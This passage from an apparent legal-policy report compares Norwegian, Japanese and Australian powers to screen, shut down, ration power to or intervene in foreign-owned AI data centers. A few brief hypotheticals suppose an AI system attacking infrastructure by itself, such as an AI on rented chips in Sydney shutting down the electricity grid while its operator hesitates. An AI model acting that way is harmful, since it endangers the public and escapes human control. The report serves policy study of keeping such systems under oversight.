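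None of this applies to new-build investments, because they involve no stake in an existing business. Renting chips doesn't give Microsoft a stake either, although a contract that gave it significant influence over the Norwegian company might count as one.

### Stopping an activity under section 2-5

Section 2-5 has none of these gaps. It lets the "King in Council" (in practice, the cabinet) make whatever decisions are necessary to prevent an activity that threatens security. It covers deliberate threats such as spying and sabotage, and any other planned or ongoing activity that may involve a "not insignificant" risk to national security interests, even if the company intends no harm.

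Those interests include Norway's independence and democratic government, its defence, its relations with other countries, its economic stability and the basic functioning of society. Cabinet can act even if another law or an earlier permit allows the activity, so a data center isn't protected by having every approval it needs. Under the section, cabinet "should" first ask expert bodies for advice, but this isn't an absolute requirement.

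This power covers some AI cases that are difficult to handle under British law, such as a secure cluster that is training a dangerous model. Norway's cabinet would only have to show that the training might create a more than trivial risk to national security and that stopping it was necessary. It could also act before construction began, since the section covers planned activities.

Cabinet's power to prevent activities is less suited to taking computing capacity for the state, because a shortage of chips for Norwegian researchers isn't an activity that anyone is carrying out. The government would have a better argument if an American company were about to cut off a service that Norwegian hospitals depended on. Cabinet could perhaps order the company's Norwegian subsidiary not to carry out the cutoff, since it would be a planned activity. The order might achieve very little if the company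 could cut the service from the United States.

Section 2-5 sets no maximum duration for a decision and gives the owner no right to compensation. The state can enforce a decision without first winning a lawsuit. Since June 2024, anyone who breaches a decision deliberately or through negligence can face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. A court can review whether the cabinet stayed within the law, but judges would probably be reluctant to replace the cabinet's assessment of the security risk with their own.

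The word "necessary" is therefore the main legal limit. If cabinet could remove the risk by barring one customer or making the operator disconnect a few servers, closing the whole site would be hard to justify. The wording still leaves ministers considerable freedom, and owners have few published cases to help them predict how ministers will use it.

### The blocked sale of Bergen Engines

The best-known use of section 2-5 involved a foreign owner from an allied country. In February 2021 the British company Rolls-Royce agreed to sell Bergen Engines, a Norwegian manufacturer of engines for ships and power plants, to the Russian-controlled TMH Group for about €150 million. Bergen Engines' customers included the Norwegian navy.

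No ministry had put Bergen Engines under the Security Act, so the ownership review didn't apply. The cabinet instead used section 2-5 to stop the sale in March. It concluded that the engines and their technology would have been of great military value to Russia. Rolls-Royce later sold the company for less to Langley Holdings, another British company. Section 2-5 gave Rolls-Royce no right to recover the difference.

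The case confirms that the cabinet can use section 2-5 against a company that the rest of the Act does not cover, and can do so within weeks. It also shows that an owner from an allied country can lose money without being accused of anything. If Nscale wanted to sell the Narvik site to a buyer the government distrusted, it could end up in the same position as Rolls-Royce.

The case is much weaker evidence that Norway would interfere with a data center that allies own and use. The cabinet wanted to keep military technology from Russia, and it left Rolls-Royce in control of the factory. Ministers would presumably stop Microsoft's work at Narvik only if the danger were much more immediate, because the company is from Norway's most important military ally.

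### A general screening law is still only a proposal

A 2023 committee report to the Norwegian government criticized the existing investment controls as too narrow and fragmented. A ministry has to put each company under the Security Act individually, so officials may not discover that a company is important until someone tries to buy it, as happened with Bergen Engines.

The trade ministry has been preparing an Investment Control Act that would cover everyone active in certain sectors. The lawyers at BAHR expected a consultation paper in spring 2026. In June, Wiersholm's *Navigating the new EU FDI Screening Regulation in Norwegian M&A* still described the work as ongoing. As of December 2026, the law is best treated as a proposal. Whether it would cover data centers and new-build investments will depend on the final list of sectors and on how it defines an investment.

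A general screening law could help American owners if it listed data centers, because a buyer would know in advance that it had to notify the government and could get an answer before paying. At present, a deal may need no notice and still end with a cabinet decision under section 2-5. A new law probably wouldn't remove that risk unless it also limited section 2-5.

### Rules for running a data center

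The justice ministry (Justis- og beredskapsdepartementet) had argued in a white paper that Norway needed stronger legislation on digital security and data centers. A new Electronic Communications Act took effect on 1 January 2025 and regulates data centers for the first time. The Norwegian Communications Authority supervises operators above a fairly low power threshold, who must register with it, maintain adequate security and prepare for emergencies. A facility with 100 megawatts of equipment far exceeds the threshold.

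These duties fall on the data center operator, which at Narvik is probably Nordscale or Nscale's Norwegian company. Renting capacity doesn't by itself make Microsoft a data center operator. It's less clear how far the communications authority could go in making an operator serve hospitals before commercial customers, or in restricting what customers do with their chips. If there were a serious threat to national security, cabinet could use section 2-5 without settling that question.

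The Narvik project's publicly known dispute with regulators so far has been over waste heat. Anyone building a data center above 2 megawatts must study how others could use the heat, and get the study approved before starting work. The energy regulator, NVE, found that Nscale had started building without one and called this a serious breach of the Energy Act. On 29 September 2026 it ordered Nscale to submit the study and warned of fines if it did not do so by 15 November, according to Teknisk Ukeblad.

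A missing heat study is unlikely to close a project this large. But the dispute shows that an owner can come into conflict with a host state over ordinary environmental rules, and that officials who want to pressure a data center have milder options than the Security Act.

### Powers for war and supply crises

Three other laws could let the state control the Narvik site or take equipment from it. Only one can apply when national security is not in danger.

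| Law | What triggers it | Who decides | What it could reach at a data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency preparedness act (1950) | War, the threat of war, or danger to Norway's independence or security | Cabinet | Almost anything, including chips and electricity, through temporary rules that override other laws |
| Military requisition act (1951) | War, the threat of war, or mobilization | Military authorities | Buildings, equipment and supplies that the armed forces need |
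| Business preparedness act (2011) | A crisis that disrupts the supply of goods or services | The government, mainly through the trade ministry | Orders about who gets goods and services first, possibly including computing |

The 1950 act is the broadest because it lets the cabinet make rules that would normally require a vote in parliament. It doesn't strictly require war, since a severe cyber attack on the power grid or a political crisis with a hostile neighbor might endanger Norway's security before any fighting began. The cabinet could then ration electricity, restrict what data centers work on or put their equipment under state control. Parliament could repeal the rules, but they could take effect before it voted.

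Under the 1951 act, the armed forces can take specific property they need. They could presumably requisition a data center's building, generators or servers, but they couldn't do so just to help Norwegian companies train models. In peacetime, they also notify the owners of vehicles, boats, buildings or machines that they would want in a war. An owner who receives a notice keeps the property for the time being and has time to plan.

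The 2011 act deals with shortages, whatever their cause. If a cable failure or a foreign company's withdrawal left Norway short of cloud computing, the government could try to use the act to make the remaining suppliers serve essential customers first. Computing is a service, so the act plausibly covers it, though lawmakers were thinking more of things like food and fuel. In an electricity shortage, the government would normally use the rationing rules in the Energy Act instead. A large data center is an obvious place to cut demand, since one order could free up as much power as tens of thousands of homes use.

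Norway's constitution requires full compensation when the state takes property for public use. This should protect Nscale if the army seized its chips, whichever law the army relied on. The principle has also been applied abroad, in a 1922 arbitration that Norway won against the United States over ships the US had requisitioned from Norwegian owners. But the constitution gives much weaker protection against rules that restrict the use of property without taking it from its owner. An order to keep the chips switched off for six months could cost Nscale nearly as much as losing them for that time, and it might receive no compensation.

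Microsoft would be in a worse position than Nscale, because it does not own the land and probably does not own the chips. Any compensation for those would go to Nscale. Microsoft would have to rely on its contract, which may excuse Nscale from delivering if a government order makes delivery impossible.

### What Norway could do in practice

Norway could very easily shut down the Narvik site. Nordkraft owns the regional grid and 49 percent of the company that runs the facility, according to Nscale (2026). The cabinet could order Nordkraft, which is mostly owned by Norwegian municipalities, to cut the site's outside power without agreement from anyone in London or Seattle. Backup generators would only delay the shutdown.

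Keeping the site running against its owner's wishes would be harder, but perhaps not as hard as at a data center with only foreign staff. Nordscale is recruiting technicians and managers in Narvik, who should be able to keep the electricity and cooling going. They might still be unable to use the chips, because Nscale's software divides work among the chips and Microsoft decides what runs on the capacity it rents. If either company locked its systems from abroad, Norway would have the same problem as Britain would after seizing an AI cluster.

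The Norwegian state also has money at stake. Its export credit agency, Eksfin, joined four banks in committing $790 million to the project in May 2026, according to Nscale (2026). Aker, a major Norwegian company, is one of Nscale's largest shareholders. A long shutdown would hurt Eksfin, Aker and the municipalities that own Nordkraft. None of them could veto a decision under section 2-5, but ministers would hear from all of them before deciding.

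## Japan: the 2026 screening reform and narrower emergency powers

Japan requires notice of more foreign investments than Britain does, but it has weaker powers over a data center that is already running. It has no equivalent of the Norwegian cabinet's power to stop any activity that threatens national security. Japan's parliament reformed investment screening in May 2026, and most of the changes take effect in 2027. The constitution has no emergency clause, so in a crisis the government relies on ordinary statutes, most of them written for wars and natural disasters.

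### Who has to notify the government

The Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 leaves foreign investment free in principle. But foreign investors must notify the government before investing in "designated sectors," which include weapons, electricity, telecommunications and, since 2019, software and information processing services. The finance ministry's 2026 annual report, *外為法・投資審査制度 年次報告書*, explains the current rules.

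The duty starts at a single share in an unlisted company or 1 percent of a listed one. It also covers opening a branch, taking over a business, making certain loans of more than a year, and voting to put the investor's own people on the board.

A Japanese company counts as a foreign investor if foreigners hold at least half of its votes, so the Tokyo subsidiary of an American cloud company has to file notices. In the year to March 2026, such companies filed 615 notices of share purchases, and 227 of them had an American ultimate parent.

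These rules can reach some new-build investments. An American company that sets up a Japanese subsidiary to run a data center acquires shares in it, and acquires more each time it adds capital. If the subsidiary works in a designated sector, ministers can review the project by reviewing those share acquisitions. They would have no acquisition to review if an established subsidiary built a second site with its own profits.

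Whether a data center company is in a designated sector depends on what it does, not on how many chips it has. A company that processes data for customers is probably in one. Japan added cloud programs to the list in 2023 as a "core" sector, meaning one where an investment could do particular harm to national security. A company that only owns a building and leases it to an operator may be outside the list because its business is property.

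Passive investors can often skip the notice if they stay off the board, don't propose selling or closing a sensitive business, and don't access its unpublished technical information. The conditions are stricter in core sectors, and the exemption doesn't apply to unlisted core companies. The exemption is of little use to an American company that wants to run a data center, since running one means appointing managers and seeing technical information.

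### Two interventions in eighteen years

The finance minister and the minister responsible for the sector review each notice together. The investor has to wait 30 days. Ministers can shorten this period or extend it to four months. The average review took 9.2 working days in the year to March 2026.

If ministers find a threat to national security, they consult an advisory council and can then recommend that the investor change or drop the deal. If the investor refuses, ministers can issue a binding order, and if the investor breaks that order, they can require it to sell the shares. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of ¥1 million or three times the value of the investment, whichever is higher. The screening rules provide no compensation, though an investor can ask a court to cancel an order.

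Investors filed 16,631 notices between April 2020 and March 2026, and ministers issued no formal recommendations or orders in that period. They have intervened formally only twice. In 2008 they stopped The Children's Investment Fund, which is British-run and registered in the Cayman Islands, from buying more shares in the electricity company J-Power. In April 2026 they recommended that MBK Partners drop its bid for Makino Milling Machine, which makes machine tools with military uses. MBK is based in South Korea, according to Mondaq's *Japan Blocks Foreign Acquisition On National Security Grounds Signaling Increased Scrutiny*.

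Neither buyer came from a hostile country, so coming from a friendly one doesn't guarantee approval. The target's business seems to matter a great deal. At about the same time, ministers let MBK buy the aluminium company Altemira (金本, Daiwa Institute of Research, *外為法の投資審査制度の見直しの動向*, 2026).

The formal record also understates how often the government influences deals. Officials talk to investors during the review, and an investor who expects a refusal can withdraw quietly. There were 484 withdrawals in the year to March 2026, about one for every seven notices that went forward. Some investors withdrew to correct their paperwork and filed again, so nobody outside the government can tell how many deals officials discouraged.

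Investors can also win approval by promising to reduce the risk, for example by agreeing not to look at secret information or not to propose closing a business whose products Japan needs. For an AI cluster, the second promise could stop an American owner from shutting the site or moving its chips elsewhere.

### The reform of May 2026

Parliament passed the amendment on 29 May 2026, and the government promulgated it on 5 June. According to the Ministry of Finance's *The Act Partially Amending the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act* (2026), the amendment is meant to encourage useful foreign investment while dealing with investments that threaten national security.

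| Change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ministers must consult other government bodies when national security requires it | In force since 5 June 2026 |
| Some purchases of a Japanese company's foreign owner need prior notice | Passed, due to start by June 2027 |
| Investors must report promised safeguards and give notice before changing them | Passed, due to start by June 2027 |
| Ministers can act after the fact on some high-risk investments outside the designated sectors | Passed, due to start by June 2027 |
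| Fewer information technology businesses will need prior notice | Planned through separate rules |

The rule on indirect purchases matters most to American owners because it could make a merger between two American companies subject to Japanese approval. Suppose an American company buys another that owns a Japanese data center operator. Under the current rules, the buyer doesn't have to notify the Japanese government. Once the new rule takes effect, it will normally have to give notice if it acquires at least half the votes in the other American company and thereby gains at least half of the Japanese operator.

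Enforcing that rule abroad could be difficult. If an order to the new parent wouldn't work, ministers will be able to order the company that directly holds the Japanese shares to sell them. This would in effect require the sale of the Japanese business while leaving the rest of the merger alone.

For high-risk investors, the threshold for the Japanese stake falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. This group includes foreign governments, state-owned companies, and investors that a foreign law or contract requires to help a government gather intelligence. The definition names no country, and a literal reading might raise questions about American cloud companies, which US surveillance law can compel to hand over data. Japan seems unlikely to read it that way, given how much American companies invest there.

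Finance ministry officials 春木, 柏木 and colleagues (2026) explain the reasons for the reform in *対内直接投資審査制度の高度化について*, an article in the ministry's magazine. They describe indirect purchases as a way around the existing rules. They also argue that a harmless business can become important after a foreigner has bought it, as makers of masks and medical gowns did during the pandemic. The new power to intervene afterwards is for those cases. It will apply only to high-risk investors with at least 10 percent of a company, and only for five years after the investment.

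#### The new review committee

On 29 June 2026 the government set up the Japan Foreign Investment Committee, which commentators often compare to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States. The finance ministry and the National Security Secretariat co-chair it, and the foreign, industry and defense ministries are its main members. Through the committee, these bodies can share information about investors and work out where a Japanese company fits in military supply chains.

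The committee is less powerful than the comparison with its American counterpart suggests. The reform does not create a standalone central body like the American one, according to the lawyers Kang and Belosludova (2026) in *Japan Passes FEFTA Amendments Expanding FDI Screening*. The finance minister and the minister responsible for the sector still decide. But the defense ministry now regularly takes part in the discussion, which may make reviews of large AI clusters more cautious.

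#### Less screening for ordinary technology deals

Japan plans to shorten its list of technology businesses, while Britain plans to add third-party operated data centers to its mandatory list. Information and communications businesses accounted for 56 percent of the sector entries in Japanese notices in the year to March 2025. Japan's government wants to keep only those where cybersecurity requires a review, though it also plans to add companies that hold certain important technologies.

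The government hasn't settled which businesses will leave the screening list. If ordinary data processing is removed, an American company could buy a Japanese data center operator without prior screening. Ministers could then use their new power to intervene after the purchase only if they classed the buyer as high-risk. 金本 expects the change to bring more foreign money into AI start-ups.

### Infrastructure companies and their suppliers

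The Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022 affects data centers through their customers. It requires designated infrastructure companies to get a government review before they install critical equipment or outsource its maintenance. The review is meant to keep a foreign power from using the equipment to disrupt essential services.

In July 2025 the review covered 257 companies in 15 sectors, including electricity, water, railways, telecommunications, finance and ports, according to the 2026 recommendations of the government's expert panel on economic security law (経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議, *経済安全保障の更なる推進に向けた提言*). Data centers and cloud services are not a separate sector. A covered telecoms company could also own data centers, but an American company does not become subject to the review just by running a large AI cluster in Japan.

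The law is more likely to affect the American company as a supplier. When a Japanese bank wants to run a critical system in an American cloud, it has to submit its plan and normally wait 30 days, though the government can extend the wait by up to three months. If the risk of sabotage is high, ministers can recommend and then order changes, such as a different supplier. If the bank switched suppliers, the American company would lose its business, but the cluster would keep running.

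Draft rules would make these plans more specific. The infrastructure company would have to name the cloud region it uses and, if its equipment sits in someone else's building, the data center company. The government expected the rules to take effect in the winter of 2026–27. Papers from the panel's July meeting also list what officials might ask about a supplier, including its ownership and the nationality of the people doing the work (経済安全保障法制に関する有識者会議's *第３回基幹インフラに関する検討会合 議事のポイント・検討会合資料* (2026)).

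Parliament amended the Act on 10 June 2026 and added medical care to the sectors it can cover, though that addition doesn't have to take effect until December 2027. The first hospitals covered are likely to be large ones with advanced treatment. An American company that stores patient records for those hospitals could then face a review through them, as it can now through a bank.

In January 2026 the expert panel recommended studying direct rules for data centers and cloud providers. These could include protection against compromised suppliers and a way for the government to learn where data centers are and how they operate. The panel also warned against holding back construction that investors were already funding. In April the economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, told parliament that the government was still studying the idea, according to the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) record *経済安全保障推進法等改正法案の審議について*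 (2026).

A clause that the lower house added to the June amendment requires the government to study further economic security measures "promptly." Committees in both houses also asked for stronger protection against AI-driven cyber attacks and named Anthropic's Claude Mythos as an example. As of December 2026, direct rules for data centers appear to be only an idea under study.

Under the 2022 Act, the state can also acquire a factory or equipment, and pay a company to run it, if private companies can no longer supply a product on the government's critical list. Cloud programs have been on the list since December 2022. The power seems designed for buying facilities rather than seizing them, so it would help most if an American owner were willing to sell.

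### What the state can do inside private computers

A May 2025 law, usually called the active cyber defense law, goes further than the equipment review because it lets the state act on computers directly. Since 1 October 2026, designated infrastructure companies have had to register important computers and report intrusions. The wider scheme lets the government use some communications data and the police and Self-Defense Forces (Japan's military) enter and neutralize computers used in an attack, according to a newsletter by the law firm Miyake (三宅法律事務所's *サイバー対処能力強化法* (2026)).

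The police can tell a server's administrator to stop the harmful activity, or connect to the server and stop it themselves. They normally need approval from an independent commission first. The prime minister can bring in the Self-Defense Forces for especially serious attacks from abroad. The legislation required these powers to take effect by late November 2026.

If hackers took over part of an American-owned cluster near Tokyo and used it to attack the power grid, the police could delete the hackers' program or block its connections, whoever owned the machines. Unlike a British direction, this power wouldn't depend on whose systems the attacker had compromised. The law would probably work the same way if an AI system launched the attack by itself, but no court has considered that question.

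The power lasts only as long as the threat. It doesn't let the police use the chips for government work, and it would be a poor basis for stopping a training run on a secure cluster out of fear of what the finished model might do.

### Why the constitution has no emergency clause

Japan's constitution of 1889 let the emperor issue emergency decrees when parliament wasn't sitting, and declare martial law. The current constitution, in force since 1947, omits such powers. The minister Tokujiro Kanamori told parliament in 1946 that emergency powers were convenient for a government but easy to abuse. He thought it safer to pass laws for emergencies in advance and to call parliament into session when something unexpected happened.

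Japan's constitution allows the upper house to meet alone in an emergency if the lower house has been dissolved. The Liberal Democratic Party has long wanted to add a broader emergency clause, but an amendment needs two-thirds of each house and a majority in a referendum.

Japan's cabinet has no equivalent to British ministers' power under the Civil Contingencies Act to make temporary laws on almost any subject. Japan's parliament could still pass a law aimed at one data center, as Britain did for its steelworks. Unlike British courts, Japanese courts could strike down such a law if it violated the constitution, although they have rarely used that power.

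### Requisition in a war or disaster

Two existing laws let officials use or take private property in an emergency.

| | Self-Defense Forces Act | Disaster Countermeasures Basic Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An armed attack on Japan, or a clear and imminent danger of one, after the prime minister has ordered a defense operation | A natural disaster or certain large accidents |
| Who acts | Mainly prefectural governors, at the military's request | Mayors, governors and some national agencies |
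| What they can do | Use land, buildings and goods; take some goods outright | Use or take property needed for the emergency response |
| Payment | Compensation for losses that would normally result | Compensation for losses that would normally result |

No prime minister has ordered a defense operation, so nobody knows how governors would apply the first law to a data center. Governors could probably use the building, and perhaps the servers. Taking chips outright might be easier at a distributor's warehouse, because the power to take goods covers those held by businesses that make, sell, store or transport them. A company that uses its own chips to train a model doesn't obviously fit that description.

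The disaster law is better suited to natural disasters than to a runaway AI system. After an earthquake, a mayor could plausibly use a data center's generators or open its grounds to rescue teams. An AI system that blacked out a city might count as a large accident under this law, but the police could act more directly under the cyber law.

In a severe disaster, the prime minister can also declare a disaster emergency. If parliament can't meet in time, the cabinet can then issue temporary decrees on a few subjects, such as rationing scarce necessities, capping prices and delaying debt payments. These subjects don't include commandeering computing power. The government chose not to declare a disaster emergency even after the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011.

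Both laws provide for paying the owner, and the constitution separately requires "just compensation" when the state takes private property for public use. An American owner may have a further claim under a 1953 treaty between Japan and the United States. But compensation for losses that "normally result" from a month's use of a data center might cover rent and damage but not the delay of an AI model, which could cost its developer far more. The state usually pays no compensation for restrictions that apply to everyone.

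### Limiting a data center through its electricity

In the summer of 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, the Japanese government ordered cuts in electricity use. A government with the authority to ration electricity can limit an AI cluster without a law specific to data centers, and it does not have to review the cluster's owner, enter the building or decide whether the cluster's work is dangerous.

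The effect of a cut in electricity use on a cluster depends on the cut's size and timing. Suppose officials told a 100-megawatt site to use 10 megawatts less on weekday afternoons. The operator could switch off some chips, run backup generators, or lower the power limit on every chip, which usually reduces speed by a smaller percentage than it reduces power. A training run would slow down for a few hours a day and return to full speed at night. If the cut were 50 megawatts around the clock for three months, the owner might have to abandon the schedule or move the work to another country.

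An operator could also choose which work to protect. It might keep answering users' requests and pause a training run, or do the reverse if a new model mattered more to the parent company. Officials might exempt the services that hospitals and banks rely on, though that would be harder in a shared building.

Electricity rationing is a clumsy way to stop one dangerous model, because the same rule would also restrict factories and offices. But it is a more realistic risk to an American owner than wartime requisition. A hot summer and a few failed power plants could cause a shortage, and the owner would have trouble arguing that the government had singled it out.

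## Australia: government intervention in critical data centers

If hackers break into an important Australian data center and the company that runs it can't or won't remove them, the government can send in its signals intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD). ASD can then change how the company's machines work, copy or delete data, and carry computers out of the building. The Australian power is mainly for rescuing the systems under attack, while Japan's new cyber law is aimed mainly at computers that an attacker is using.

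The Australian government's power to intervene in critical data centers comes from the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*. The Act originally covered electricity, gas, water and ports. Since December 2021 it has covered 11 sectors, including data storage or processing.

### Which data centers qualify

Most of the Act's duties apply only to a "critical infrastructure asset." A data center in a listed sector qualifies only if its operator sells storage or processing commercially and knowingly uses the facility "wholly or primarily" to handle business critical data for a government body or for the company responsible for another critical asset, such as a major bank or power network. Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run critical infrastructure.

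A site used only to train AI models would probably fail this test. An owner that trains its own models there isn't selling a service to anyone, and an owner that rents the chips to an AI company is usually serving a customer the test doesn't cover. The test has no size threshold, so a 500-megawatt training cluster could fall outside it while a small server hall that stores hospital records qualifies.

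The home affairs minister can designate a site as critical by making rules, or by private declaration if publicity about its status would be a risk. The company normally gets 28 days to comment on a private declaration, and revealing the declaration afterwards is an offence. Under either method, the site must be critical to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security, and must relate to one of the Act's 11 sectors. The sector requirement could exclude a cluster that an AI company uses only for itself, because the Act defines the data sector by the services it sells.

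In a crisis, a training cluster can be subject to government orders even if it is not a critical asset. If an incident affects a critical asset, the minister can authorize orders about any other asset that relates to a listed sector. An attack on the power grid could therefore lead to orders for a data center that rents out chips, even if none of its customers is critical.

### What has to happen first

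The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, and that it has affected or is likely to affect a critical asset's availability, integrity, reliability or confidentiality. There must be a material risk of serious harm to Australia's stability, defence or national security. The minister must also conclude that no existing regulatory system could deal with the incident practically and effectively. If the incident is part of a declared national emergency, the minister doesn't have to show the risk of serious harm separately.

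Until December 2024 the incident had to be a cyber attack or something similar. The 2024 amendments extended the first two levels of assistance to all serious incidents, according to the Parliament of Australia's account of the bill, *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)*. A flood, a fire or a failed cooling system can now trigger them. The third level, in which ASD itself acts, still requires a cyber incident.

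| | Demand for information | Order to act | Intervention by ASD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of incident | Any serious incident | Any serious incident | Cyber incident |
| Ministers who must agree | Home affairs | Home affairs | Home affairs, defence and the prime minister |
| Must the company be unwilling or unable to respond? | No | Yes | Yes, counting everyone responsible for the asset together |
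| Longest authorization | 20 days, renewable | 20 days, renewable | 20 days, renewable |
| Maximum penalty for refusing | Fine of about A$250,000 | Two years in prison, or a fine of about A$200,000 | Fine of about A$250,000 for refusing access or help |

The fines shown are for companies and are calculated using the 2025 penalty unit of A$330. They are far smaller than the cost of stopping a large training run, so the threat of prison probably matters more to the people in charge.

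### Demands and orders

At the first level, the head of the Home Affairs department can demand information that may help the government decide whether to use another power. Examples include an asset's vulnerabilities and its links to other systems, according to the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre, a government body. The demand must be proportionate and technically feasible.

At the second level, the minister approves a specific order, and the department head passes it on to the company unchanged. The minister must be satisfied that the company is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps, and that the order is necessary, proportionate and technically feasible. The company gets a draft and 24 hours to comment, unless the delay would defeat the order's purpose. The order can't make the company attack the hackers' systems. It also can't make the company let ASD in, because that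 requires the agreement of the other two ministers.

These orders can go to the operator, to anyone with an interest of at least 10 percent in the asset, or to a company that manages part of it. The recipient can be a foreign company. An American parent that administers the chips from Seattle could therefore receive an order directly, although Australia would have trouble enforcing it in the United States.

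The 2024 change matters for AI because the minister can now order an operator to act even when the incident is not a cyber attack. Suppose an AI system running on rented chips in Sydney starts shutting down the electricity grid, and the operator hesitates to turn it off. The grid is a critical asset and the cluster relates to the data sector, so the minister could order the operator to cut the cluster's power. It is less clear whether ASD could step in, because the Act defines unauthorized interference as something done by "a person," and a court might have to decide whether the developer counted as that person. An order to the operator would not depend on the answer.

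The power might also let ministers keep a cluster running. The Act doesn't define "incident," and an American company's decision to cut off Australian banks within days could plausibly count as one. The minister could then order the local subsidiary to leave the servers on. But the Act wouldn't help much against a secure cluster training a dangerous model, because the training would not yet have affected any critical asset.

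### When the intelligence agency steps in

Before authorizing an intervention, the minister must conclude that an order to the company wouldn't be a practical and effective response. The prime minister and defence minister can agree orally, but must put their agreement in writing within 48 hours.

The permitted steps include installing software for analysis, restoring data, disconnecting machines from a network and altering how they function. The agency can also copy data, which includes model weights, but it could copy the weights only if doing so was reasonably necessary to deal with the incident, for example to check whether an intruder had changed them. It couldn't use this power to run the model for government research.

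Staff of the Australian Signals Directorate can require the company to let them in and to provide information or help, which might include encryption keys. If the company refuses entry, the staff can enter anyway, and police can use reasonable force against property. Nobody may use force against a person under this power. A company that holds its keys only in the United States could still keep them from the agency, though obstructing officials can be a separate crime.

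The agency's head and staff, and any police who help, are immune from civil and criminal liability for what they do under the power. The agency must return equipment it has taken when the authorization ends or the equipment is no longer needed. The Act also protects a company, and the rest of its corporate group, from damages claims over steps taken in good faith to obey an order or a demand for help, but an American court might not honor that protection.

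Each authorization lasts at most 20 days. The minister can renew it immediately and as often as necessary, but must consider how many authorizations there have already been. The Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent watchdog, receives a copy within 48 hours. A parliamentary committee gets a report on every incident in which the department uses one of the three levels.

A company can't challenge an intervention under the ordinary statute for reviewing administrative decisions, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The High Court can still decide under the constitution whether a minister acted lawfully, but a 20-day intervention could easily end before the court rules.

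If the government acquires property, it must pay reasonable compensation, and a court sets the amount if the two sides can't agree. Permanently taking a company's chips would almost certainly count as an acquisition. Ordering the company to switch them off for three weeks probably wouldn't, because the government would gain no property.

There is no well-known case of ministers using any of the three levels. The department must report the number of authorizations each year, but the Act restricts what a company can reveal about one, so a foreign owner could have received an order without being publicly named.

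### Why the technology companies objected

The large American cloud companies opposed the intervention power when the government proposed it in 2020. Microsoft argued that outsiders would need too long to understand a complicated network during an attack and could make the damage worse. Amazon Web Services wanted clearer limits on what the government could order and a way to appeal. The government answered that it would intervene only as a last resort. According to iTnews' *Second critical infrastructure security bill enters parliament* (2022), it then split the bill to pass the urgent powers first, and they became law in December 2021.

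Microsoft's objection seems even stronger for AI clusters than for ordinary cloud services. A large training run depends on custom software that coordinates thousands of chips, and few people outside the company would know how to change it safely. The "unwilling or unable" test should keep the agency away from a company that is handling an attack well. But because the minister decides whether the company has done enough, the test gives less protection when the company and the government disagree about what a reasonable step is, or when Washington has told the company not to cooperate.

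### Orders that can last longer

Section 32 of the Act creates a separate power for slower-moving risks. If there is a risk of conduct that would harm security, the home affairs minister can order the operator of a critical asset, or anyone with a large enough interest in it, to do or stop doing something. The minister must first try to negotiate in good faith and obtain an adverse assessment of the company from ASIO, the domestic security service. The power is available only if no other regulatory system can deal with the risk. The company normally has 28 days to respond to a proposed order. Section 32 sets no maximum duration, so an order could last much longer than a 20-day authorization.

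In a March 2026 consultation paper, *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers in Part 3*, the Department of Home Affairs complained that the requirements for using this power cause delay and invite lawsuits. It proposed replacing the adverse assessment with more flexible ASIO advice. The minister would have to consider other regulatory systems, but their existence would no longer rule out an order.

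In one of the paper's scenarios, a data storage company that serves several critical assets relies on an offshore contractor with links to a foreign state-owned enterprise. After negotiations fail, the minister orders the company to move its most powerful system access back to Australia. The contractor is presumably not American, but the paper also describes the risk that foreign laws can compel owners to act against Australian interests. That risk could also apply to American companies, which have to obey American law.

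The package would create three new powers:

- The minister could impose conditions on how a critical asset's owner governs or controls it. The law firm Ashurst gives security-cleared directors as an example.
- The minister could restrict the use of risky suppliers, much as British ministers could under amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.
- The minister could make a company delay telling the stock market about a cyber incident if publicity would endanger national security.

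The maximum civil penalty for a company would rise to 10,000 penalty units, or about A$3.3 million. At present, a company that disobeys a section 32 order can be fined about A$410,000.

The Department of Home Affairs received 50 written submissions on the proposed amendments. Data center and cloud companies warned that they can't always change one country's systems separately from a global network, according to the department's *Consultation on proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers in Part 3*. Other respondents asked what would happen if obeying an order broke a foreign law. In response, the department promised consultation, realistic deadlines and protection from damages claims, but this doesn't fully solve the problem for a company that must also obey another government. As of December 2026, the amendments are best treated as proposed.

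On 3 July, the department began consulting on a second set of amendments, which follow an independent review of the Act, according to Lander & Rogers' *SOCI Act 2026 reforms*. These amendments may extend the Act to more assets, according to Mondaq. A wider definition could cover training clusters that the Act does not cover now.

Parliament has also passed a defence law that allows emergency security zones around military people, equipment and operations. A zone might restrict access to a data center that does military work, but the Australian Department of Defence's *On the Record Statement* (2026) says that zones don't change who owns the land or let the department acquire it.

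### Reopening an approved investment

Australia also screens foreign investment under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975, which lets the Treasurer block an investment or attach conditions. Since 2021, foreign investors have needed approval to start a "national security business" or buy at least 10 percent of one, whatever the price. These businesses include companies responsible for critical infrastructure assets, so the rules can cover a new data center built for government customers. A cluster used only to train AI models is less likely to count, but a foreign owner would usually still need approval to buy vacant commercial land for it.

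The 2021 reforms also gave the Treasurer a last-resort power to reopen deals approved under the new rules. Broadly, the Treasurer can use it if a national security risk has arisen because the investor gave misleading information or because the business or its circumstances have changed materially. After trying to negotiate, the Treasurer can impose new conditions or order a sale. By contrast, British ministers can normally review a purchase only once.

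An Australian approval is less final for an AI company than for most investors, because AI businesses change so quickly. A site approved for ordinary cloud storage might be training one of the world's most capable models three years later. The Treasurer would still have to show that the change created a security risk before revisiting the approval. The Department of Home Affairs evidently thinks existing laws leave a gap, since it defends its proposed power to impose conditions partly as a way to address ownership risks that emerge after an approval.

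### What the 2026 framework asks of investors

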